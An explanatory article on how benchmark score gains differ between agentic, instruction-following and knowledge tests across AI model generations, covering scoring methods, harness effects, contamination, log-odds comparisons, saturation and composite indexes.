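# How benchmark gains differ between agentic, instruction-following and knowledge tests across AI model generations, and what they show about capability

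## Three kinds of test and how a gain is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer that releases a new model usually publishes its scores next to those of the model it replaces, and each release in this series counts as one model generation. Scores on different benchmarks seldom rise at the same rate. Between two generations, the score for long computer tasks may rise by tens of points while the score for factual questions barely changes.

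Much of the discussion of these gains concerns three kinds of test. In an agentic test, the model takes many steps with tools, and the score depends on the final result. An instruction-following test checks whether an answer meets stated constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on certain words. A knowledge test contains questions that a model answers mainly from facts it learned during training. The conclusions we can draw from uneven gains depend on the items in each test and on how we calculate the difference between scores.

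### What changes from one generation to the next

Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of requests paired with good answers, so that the model tends to answer a question instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. Everything after pre-training is usually called post-training.

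Some graders are short programs that take very little compute, such as one that counts the words in an answer or runs a piece of code to see whether it works. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used such programs as the reward in reinforcement learning, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists other projects that have tried the same approach. A benchmark's scoring rule and a training run's reward can therefore be the same kind of program, which is one reason to ask where a gain came from.

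A new generation may have more parameters, more or newer training text, or different post-training. Scores can also change without any change to the parameters if a model gets more thinking time, meaning it writes out more reasoning before its final answer, or access to tools such as a search engine. Thinking time alone can raise a score substantially. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same exam questions twice, and its accuracy rose from 53.5% when it answered directly to 72.6% when it reasoned in writing first.

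### Agentic tests: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from twelve open-source Python projects. According to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, the model receives the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair, but not the human repair or the tests that go with it. The model has to find the relevant files, edit them and submit a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and the tests that passed before, which should still pass. The score is the share of problems solved.

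Most of these tasks are small. According to Brand and Denain, human annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A patch can also pass every test and still introduce a bug.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wider range of work, with 89 tasks that include compiling software, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts to each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment that starts in the same state every time), a set of tests and a reference solution. The model types commands and reads the output. In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop of action and observation in an environment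 that keeps its state, so a file deleted at step three is still missing at step thirty.

A model needs a harness to do any of this. The harness is the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits, and it affects the score a great deal. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 33.2% with another. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's own tools, nearly 25 points below the 57.6% that DeepSeek reported with a different set. If a developer improves its harness between generations, the published gain combines the improvements in the model and the harness, and nobody can separate them without rerunning the old model.

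Some tests deal with this by fixing the harness. Epoch AI describes one, Datacurve's DeepSWE, in which every model works on 113 programming tasks through the same simple harness. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch to guard against contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is highly vulnerable to contamination because its projects are public and popular, and half of its bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the code and perhaps on the reports.

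### Instruction-following tests: IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more instructions, drawn from 25 types that a simple program can check. For example, one prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answer names the right person.

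Even this mechanical test produces four scores. The prompt-level score counts a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every instruction in it, while the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. Both have a strict and a loose version. Loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes bold-type markers, the first line or the last line, to allow for openings like "Sure, here it is". This occasionally passes an answer that should fail, since deleting a line can bring an overlong answer under its limit. Zhou and colleagues reported strict scores for GPT-4 of 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level for the same set of answers. A comparison between generations has to use the same type of score throughout.

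By 2025 IFEval was close to saturation, the point at which leading models score too near the maximum for a test to separate them. Pyatkin and colleagues noted scores above 80% from models as small as two billion parameters. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 instruction types rather than the general skill, and built IFBench to find out. Its 300 prompts combine previously unreleased user requests with 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. IFBench is scored the same way as IFEval, so a model that does well on IFEval and badly on IFBench has trouble with unfamiliar constraints.

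Both tests cover a narrow part of what people mean by following instructions. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's constraints all apply to the whole answer, not to a named part of it, and that none concerns content. A constraint can also conflict with the task. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word can pass the check with a useless recipe or fail it with a good one.

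### Knowledge tests: MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from law and history to physics. Most questions offer ten options, so random guessing scores a little over 10%. A program searches the model's reply for the letter of its chosen option and compares it with the answer key. If the program finds no letter, it picks an option at random.

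MMLU, the older test on which MMLU-Pro is based, mostly tested recall. MMLU-Pro is a less pure test of knowledge because Wang and colleagues added questions that take several steps to solve. Experts then reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. A higher score on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from better reasoning, without any new knowledge.

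*SimpleQA Verified* comes closer to a test of stored facts, since only 3.7% of its questions appear to need any reasoning. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made it by cutting OpenAI's original SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, questions with wrong answers, and some questions on overrepresented topics, such as the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which had 119. One remaining question asks for the full date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (June 24, 1896).

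A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If C is the first share and A the share attempted, this works out as

F1 = 2C / (1 + A)

The F1 score depends partly on how often a model answers instead of declining. Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5 on 53.8%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, so their F1 scores were 28.3 and 52.3. Claude Opus 4 may well have attempted the questions that were easier for it, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models know equally much. Still, a new generation could gain many points on this test just by declining less often.

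Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as search score almost perfectly on the same 1,000 questions. With tools, the test measures whether a model can look up an answer and copy it correctly, a useful skill that reveals almost nothing about the facts stored in its parameters. A similar test, FACTS Parametric, includes only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a model has therefore probably seen the answers in training, so a wrong answer without web access suggests a failure of recall.

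Two prominent tests often listed under "knowledge" in score tables only partly belong there. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, drawn from a larger set of 448. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on the larger set, experts in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34% despite spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. Search makes SimpleQA Verified trivial but barely helps outsiders on GPQA, because the questions often require combining specialist facts with a chain of inference, as *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also observes.

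*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mixes questions that test knowledge with questions that test reasoning. Its 2,500 questions come from nearly a thousand specialists. One is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which a person would have to know already. Another is about the class of graphs for which a certain random process settles into a uniform distribution, which a good mathematician could work out from the definitions. The organisers also compared models' answers with and without search, and removed questions that were easy to find online. Mathematics makes up about 45% of the text-only questions, according to *ReThinker* (2026), so a model that improves only at mathematics will still gain on this exam.

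### Three ways to state a gain

Write s₁ for the old score and s₂ for the new one, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The simplest measure is the gain in percentage points, and the other two relate that gain to the room that was left:

- point gain = 100 × (s₂ − s₁)
- reduction in error = (s₂ − s₁) / (1 − s₁)
- log-odds gain = ln[s₂ / (1 − s₂)] − ln[s₁ / (1 − s₁)]

The reduction in error is the fraction by which the failure rate falls. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share failed. On this scale, a gain of a given number of percentage points is larger near 0% or 100% than in the middle. A rise from 45% to 55% adds 0.40, while a rise from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90% adds 0.81.

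Suppose a model improves from 86% to 90% on a knowledge test, from 80% to 88% on an instruction-following test, and from 20% to 50% on an agentic test.

| Test | Old score | New score | Point gain | Reduction in error | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 86% | 90% | 4 | 29% | 0.38 |
| Instruction following | 80% | 88% | 8 | 40% | 0.61 |
| Agentic | 20% | 50% | 30 | 37.5% | 1.39 |

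The agentic gain is almost four times the instruction-following gain when measured in points, but the instruction-following gain is slightly larger when measured by reduction in error. The agentic test ranks first again in log-odds, by a smaller margin than in points. The order of the three tests therefore depends on the measure, and arithmetic alone can't determine which measure is correct.

If 8% of the knowledge questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the model never gets credit for them, the highest possible score is 92%. On the remaining questions, the model has gone from 86 out of 92 to 90 out of 92, a log-odds gain of ln(90/2) − ln(86/6), or 1.14. That is three times the earlier figure and a little below the agentic gain. The error on these questions has fallen by two thirds, the largest reduction of the three tests, so the knowledge gain may be among the strongest, although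 it first looked like the weakest.

However, the corrected gain is sensitive to the assumed share of faulty questions. If that share is 7% instead of 8%, the gain is 0.89, and if it is 9%, the gain is 1.65. Near the top of a scale, the log-odds measure depends on a handful of items and on an error rate that people usually know only roughly.

### Floors, ceilings and small samples

Faulty questions keep the highest attainable score below 100%, and guessing keeps the lowest expected score above zero. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes how Epoch corrects for both before combining many tests into one index. It rescales each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score as 1. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when that test was new. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the corrected score is 14/75, or about 19%. Correcting for faulty questions can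 change a score even more. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the items in the three lower tiers contained errors, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers is about 70% of the highest attainable score.

For many tests, nobody knows the ceiling this well. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but an expert who disagrees may be wrong. The best score on GPQA Diamond reached 95.45%, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs saturated tests like this one on new releases. Two successive models could differ considerably in scientific ability and both score around 95%.

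Phan and colleagues warn against reading small movements near zero on Humanity's Last Exam as progress. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models of the day had failed, so the first scores were low partly by design. When models try such questions again, they get a few right by luck.

Chance affects every score, and it matters most on agentic tests because they tend to be short. If one treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error of a score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, that comes to 5 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The invented agentic gain of 30 points survives this easily, since the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. The knowledge gain of 4 points would mean nothing on 100 questions, where the standard error of the difference is 4.6. On a test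 as long as MMLU-Pro it drops to 0.4 and the gain is secure. (These figures treat the two scores as independent. A comparison task by task is usually somewhat tighter.)

Real agentic results can rest on even fewer tasks. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 began at 58.33% (21 of 36 tasks) on a development portion of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with an interval from roughly 42% to 74%. DeepSWE runs each model through the whole test four times, which averages out the randomness in the model's behaviour but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks.

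Even with perfect measurement, a one-point gain would not always represent the same gain in ability. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o about 1 point ahead of its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU and 9 points ahead on MMLU-Pro, although the two tests cover overlapping subjects. The gaps also differ in log-odds, at about 0.09 on MMLU and 0.41 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU had more easy questions, which both models answered correctly, and more faulty ones, which neither could reliably get right. The size of a gain depends on how many questions fall in the range of difficulty where the two models differ.

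Agentic tests add a further complication because a task can fail at any step. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, each with the same independent probability, a 20% success rate on the whole task corresponds to 92.3% per step, and a 50% success rate to 96.6%. On these assumptions, the hypothetical 30-point agentic gain comes from an improvement of about 4 points per step, the same as the gain on the knowledge test. The model is crude, since real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes.

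## Published scores from one generation to the next

Most comparisons between generations start from published scores, either from the table a developer publishes with a new model or from organisations that run the same tests on many developers' models. Both sources usually show the direction of a change correctly, and often its rough size. They are far less useful for finding the cause, because a new model tends to be tested with a new harness, a different allowance of thinking time and sometimes a new version of the test.

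### What a launch table leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with models from Anthropic and Google in about forty rows of scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 66 tasks, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, measured a similar gain, with 56% for Astra and 37% for Sol. The size of the gain is still uncertain because the benchmark has only 66 tasks. On the same assumptions as in the previous section, the 95% interval for a rise from 37% to 56% is about 2 to 36 points.

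The reason for the gain is harder to establish. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which determines how much thinking time the model is allowed, and this setting can affect scores more than the generation does. Epoch AI lists three GPQA Diamond scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (66%, 77% and 80%) and four for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4 (between 67% and 79%). The spread within each model probably comes from different amounts of thinking time. The newer model's best score is one point lower than the older model's, but a careless choice of scores to compare could show a 13-point gain or a 13-point loss.

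Prompts change too. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code changes. OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid needless test files, reuse existing utilities and aim for clean, mergeable code. OpenAI says it took the message from its coding product and did not optimise it for the test, but the table does not show how much of Astra's 4-to-6-point lead over Sol comes from the message.

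*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI documented GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Comparing GPT-5 with the earlier GPT-4o therefore means comparing a multi-model system with a single model.

Developers also choose which test scores to publish. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. OpenAI's table for Astra has no row for a dedicated instruction-following test or a closed-book factual test, although OpenAI describes Astra in the announcement as better at keeping earlier constraints in mind when a task changes. Several biology and chemistry rows include only OpenAI's own models. The table does include an unfavorable result, with Astra well behind a competitor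 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Outside organisations publish whatever results their tests produce, which removes part of this problem. Epoch AI says this is why it adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to developers' figures when it calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single score for each model.

### Three model lines compared

The table below follows OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's larger models from Claude Opus 4 onward, and two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each cell gives the old and new scores in per cent and the gain in both points and log-odds. A dash means there is no matched pair of scores, and an asterisk marks figures from OpenAI's own tables.

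The other figures come from independent evaluators. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on the 2024 and 2025 models, and where it lists several scores for one model, the table shows the highest. Epoch AI took the results for Aider Polyglot, a set of programming problems it classes as agentic coding, from an outside leaderboard. Artificial Analysis produced the IFBench scores, which Ai2, the research institute that created the test, reported in May 2026. AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis's own test of factual recall.

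| Old and new model | Agentic | Instruction following | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | – | – | GPQA Diamond 49 → 85: +36; 1.77 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | – | IFBench 73.9 → 75.9: +2.0; 0.11 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0 37 → 56: +19; 0.77 | – | GPQA Diamond 94.6 → 96.0*: +1.4; 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 → Opus 4.1 | – | – | GPQA Diamond 76 → 77: +1; 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | – | – | – |
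| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 44.5 → 55.8*: +11.3; 0.45 | – | AA-Omniscience 65 → 67: +2; 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3, Dec 2024 → Mar 2025 | Aider Polyglot 48.4 → 55.1: +6.7; 0.27 | – | GPQA Diamond 57 → 68: +11; 0.47 |
| DeepSeek R1, Jan → May 2025 | Aider Polyglot 56.9 → 71.4: +14.5; 0.64 | – | GPQA Diamond 72 → 76: +4; 0.21 |

The published scores have the widest gaps in the Opus line. AI Stats, a site that tracks developers' claims, lists Humanity's Last Exam scores of 53.1% for Opus 4.6 and 54.7% for Opus 4.7, but it labels only the second as obtained with tools. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5.5 at 66% on a newer version of AA-Omniscience. These scores come from different tests, so they don't help to compare Opus 5 with Opus 5.5. Claude Fable is a separate Anthropic line, included because its two generations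 have a matched pair of scores for two of the three kinds of test.

In three of the four rows with both an agentic and a knowledge score, the agentic score rose more by either measure. The exception is DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which gained more on science questions than on programming. The largest gain in the table is also on a knowledge test, GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 36 points higher than GPT-4o. But those two models were released fifteen months apart. Many of the questions also need reasoning, not just facts, so the gain doesn't show how much more GPT-5 knows.

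Log-odds give a rough estimate of how much of these differences comes from the starting score. Astra's gain of 0.31 on GPQA Diamond would equal 7.6 points if Sol had started at 37%, as it did on Terminal-Bench, instead of 94.6%, so the starting score accounts for about a third of the 17.6-point difference between Astra's two gains. The same calculation gives about a tenth for DeepSeek R1 and almost nothing for Claude Fable 5.1, because their two tests started at more similar levels. Astra's share is the least certain, because a rise of 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about three questions, well within the range of chance.

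Artificial Analysis (2026) published changes on all three kinds of test for one release, xAI's Grok 4.3 in April 2026. Grok 4.3 scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.20 on τ²-Bench Telecom, an agentic test of technical support by phone company agents, reaching 98%. The score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, stayed at 81%, and accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, rose by 8 points. Knowledge improved most in points, but the agentic test improved far more in log-odds, by 1.31 compared with somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45 for knowledge. However, τ²-Bench Telecom has only 114 tasks, and the rise from 93% to 98% means that failures fell from about eight tasks to two. A difference of about six tasks is weak evidence for a claim about agentic ability.

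Instruction-following scores changed least in the few cases where a comparison is possible, and the best scores have hardly changed. In May 2026 Ai2 reported that Grok 4.20 led IFBench with 82.9%. Six months later, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first at 83.3% and Grok 4.20 second, although several developers had released new flagship models in between. Grok 4.3 had scored 81.3% in Ai2's list, so the 0.4-point rise in the top score may come from a different effort setting.

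Although the record has stalled, scores differ widely between developers. In Ai2's list, leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, about 20 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers invest heavily in coding and tool use because gains there carry over to other tests, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. This is an informed opinion about other companies' training that published scores alone cannot confirm.

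### Uneven gains within one release

GPT-6 Astra set a new record on the ECI in September 2026, but in OpenAI's own table it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. In the same table, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, 61.2 to 65.7, and led GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points. The two indexes can rank models differently because they combine different tests.

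The table has no Humanity's Last Exam score for Sol, so it can't show whether Astra improved on its predecessor. Older figures suggest that OpenAI has made little progress on this test. AI Stats lists 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, both with tools. Astra's result is no higher than theirs, although the Pro versions are separate, more expensive products, so the scores don't follow a single product line.

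Astra's gains on agentic tests differ so much that an average would mean little. They range from 1.4 points to 42:

| Agentic test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Point gain | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 1.84 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 1.16 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 0.84 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 |

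All of these scores come from OpenAI. Terminal-Bench Science contains research workflows from several sciences, and AutomationBench contains office tasks that span several business applications. The starting score can't explain the whole pattern, since the gain on DeepSWE is tiny even in log-odds. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench both involve programming in a terminal, but on DeepSWE alone, Astra would seem hardly better than Sol.

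Astra did worse than Sol on one agentic test, GDPval-AA v2, which uses professional tasks from 44 occupations. Graders compare two models' finished work side by side, and their preferences are turned into Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Artificial Analysis found Astra about 45 points below Sol. Under the standard Elo formula, this means graders would prefer Astra's work in about 44% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it stopped sooner. If so, the drop reflects how long Astra worked before stopping, which further training or a different prompt might change.

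Claude Fable 5.1's results in OpenAI's table are similarly mixed. It scored 11.3 points higher than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 14 points higher on AutomationBench, but fell from 69.9% to 67.4% on DeepSWE and from 53.5% to 50.9% on the main part of FrontierCode. Drops of this size could be chance on tests with little more than a hundred tasks, but they are still a reason not to assume that a newer model is at least as good at everything.

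### Has knowledge stopped improving?

The impression that models' knowledge has stopped improving much comes mostly from older exams. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU by the time of GPT-5. All six models in OpenAI's table for Astra score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Both exams are saturated, so their scores can't show whether knowledge is still improving.

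Closed-book factual tests left far more room for improvement. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 answered only about half of the questions correctly in 2025. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, has a series of best scores. It tests models without tools on facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering.

The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 56% around March 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's list. GPT-5.5 led the list in April with 57%, and by September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67%. Accuracy rose 10 points from April to September, or 0.43 in log-odds. Even the later, trimmed version of the test has 3,000 questions, which would put the standard error of each score below one point, so chance can't explain the rise.

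The progress came in jumps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 55%, one point below its predecessor, and Fable 5.1 gained only 2 points over Fable 5. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be due to its very large size, which Elon Musk put at 3 trillion parameters. If larger models store more facts, a developer that keeps the same base model for several releases would see only small changes in recall until it trains a bigger one. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't establish that model size caused the jumps.

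A rise in accuracy can also come from more guessing. Besides accuracy, Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, with the rest answered partially or not at all. When Grok 4.3 gained 8 points of accuracy, its hallucination rate also rose by 8 points. It had become more likely to answer questions it couldn't get right, and some of its extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

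In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that most models have a lower net score (right answers minus wrong ones) on the new version because of this change alone. Fable 5.1's best accuracy nevertheless rose from 67% to 68%. A series that combined old and new scores would reflect the change in questions as well as differences between models.

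Results on Humanity's Last Exam are less encouraging, because Anthropic's scores barely moved in five months and stayed well short of 100%. AI Stats lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 64.5% in June, both with tools. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at 65.0% in September, but it puts Fable 5 at 63.8%, so the score for a single model varies by source. The plateau is weak evidence of how many facts the models have stored, because a model with tools can look things up and much of the exam is mathematics.

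So factual recall was still improving in 2026, though more slowly than the best results on agentic tests, and the exams that people had used to measure it mostly did not show the improvement. If top scores have flattened on any of the three kinds of test, published results point to instruction following as much as to knowledge.

### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is. They collected the top scores on 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that developers use in their reports, and calculated a saturation index for each. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best score, s₁ − s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

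- R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

When the top five models have nearly the same score, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1, but the index approaches 0 when the gap is large compared with the likely error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

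The formula calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The researchers chose this because benchmark sizes ranged from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and they did not want the largest tests to dominate. It makes the errors larger and the index higher. For the five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table, which run from 96.0% down to 93.7%, the index is 0.93. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.34, only just inside the moderate range. Akhtar and colleagues found that the ranking of benchmarks was similar either way, but that only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline count of 29.

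A high index also doesn't mean that models have mastered the task. The researchers distinguish saturation, where the top models have similar scores near the highest attainable, from stagnation, where their scores are similar but lower and may later diverge. Since the true maximum is seldom known, the index uses the best score so far instead, and so can't distinguish the two. On DeepSWE, a recent agentic test, the five best scores in OpenAI's table lie between 69.9% and 74.1%, which gives an index of 0.95, higher than for GPQA Diamond. The test already does little to separate the top models, although the best one still fails about a quarter of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the top five are spread over 20 points, the index is 0.49.

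The three leading models on IFBench in late 2026 were within 0.4 points of one another, so the test looks saturated by this kind of index, which uses only the top few scores. Ai2 found several of the most capable general models below those places, and a developer whose model scores 55% can still use IFBench to see that it has much room to improve.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, and size and age were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other features. Part of the effect of size is built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap is larger relative to that error.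 Whether a test used multiple choice or open answers made no clear difference. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Keeping the test items secret did not seem to help either, though the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. Secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, which is a different problem. The best models can still score about the same on an uncontaminated test.

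### How a composite index changes with its tests

Operators replace tests once they saturate. According to Jackson, most tests that Artificial Analysis adds to its Intelligence Index saturate within about six months. The index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis publishes its version history. In September 2025 it added two agentic tests. In January 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro, a coding test and a mathematics test. VentureBeat reported that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. Artificial Analysis also dropped IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond in September. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

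Tests in which a model works through many steps with tools rose from 40% of the index in version 4.3 (September 2026) to 60% in version 5.0.1 (November). AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% and the revised exam 10%. The index no longer has a test devoted to instruction following, although Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench separately. A model loses no points directly for ignoring word limits, but it may lose points for ignoring an instruction in an agentic task.

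The hypothetical model from the previous section gained 4 points on knowledge, 8 on instruction following and 30 on agentic work. In an index that gives half its weight to knowledge and a quarter to each of the other two, its score rises by 11.5 points. The same gains raise its score by 19.6 points if the index gives 60% of its weight to agentic work and 40% to knowledge.

New tests also lower index scores, because operators pick ones that current models find hard. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 61 on version 4.1.1 (*GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*), then at 53 on version 4.3.2 and 57 on version 5.0.1. Scores also rose slightly in August 2026 after a smaller revision, which replaced the language models that grade some answers and updated one of the agentic tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A comparison between generations is sound only if both models have scores on the same version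 of the index.

Choosing hard tests also makes future gains look larger. When Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it deliberately looked for prominent tests on which the older model of each pair had scored poorly. This is a reasonable way to capture what people noticed at the time, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the method is subjective. But the older model starts low on such tests, so gains on them will tend to be larger than gains on a fixed set of tasks.

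Epoch AI's ECI instead handles changing tests by keeping the old benchmarks and estimating each one's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken several of them. Adding a hard test therefore doesn't lower a model's score as it would in a simple average. Saturated tests still provide little information about a new model, so its score depends mostly on the tests that still separate the leading models, and a growing number of those are agentic.

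## The same tasks run again with newer models

In a rerun, one team gives old and new models the same tasks, tools and limits, and scores every result with the same program. This avoids most of the changes in harness, effort setting and test version that make published scores hard to compare. Any remaining difference should come from the models or from chance.

Contamination remains a problem, because the tasks have often been public for months or years. One model name can also cover different versions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model's parameters without notice, and that services reselling access may supply different compressed copies. They also found that like-for-like testing had been rare. Of the nine agentic benchmarks they chose, only two had ever been run on four or more of their models with the same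 harness.

### Two years of office tasks

WorkBench simulates an office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. An agent has 26 tools for reading and changing these records, and 690 tasks to complete. In one task, it must check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting at the earliest free time tomorrow. A program compares the final state of the records with the correct one, so the agent can use any sequence of steps that produces the correct result.

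In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of WorkBench tasks. Two years later, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models on the test for *WorkBench Revisited*, and the best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%. But the harness and the tasks had changed. In 2024 the model had to write each action as text in a set format, and many attempts failed because it got the format wrong. The new harness uses the structured interfaces that developers now provide for calling tools, which largely prevent such errors.

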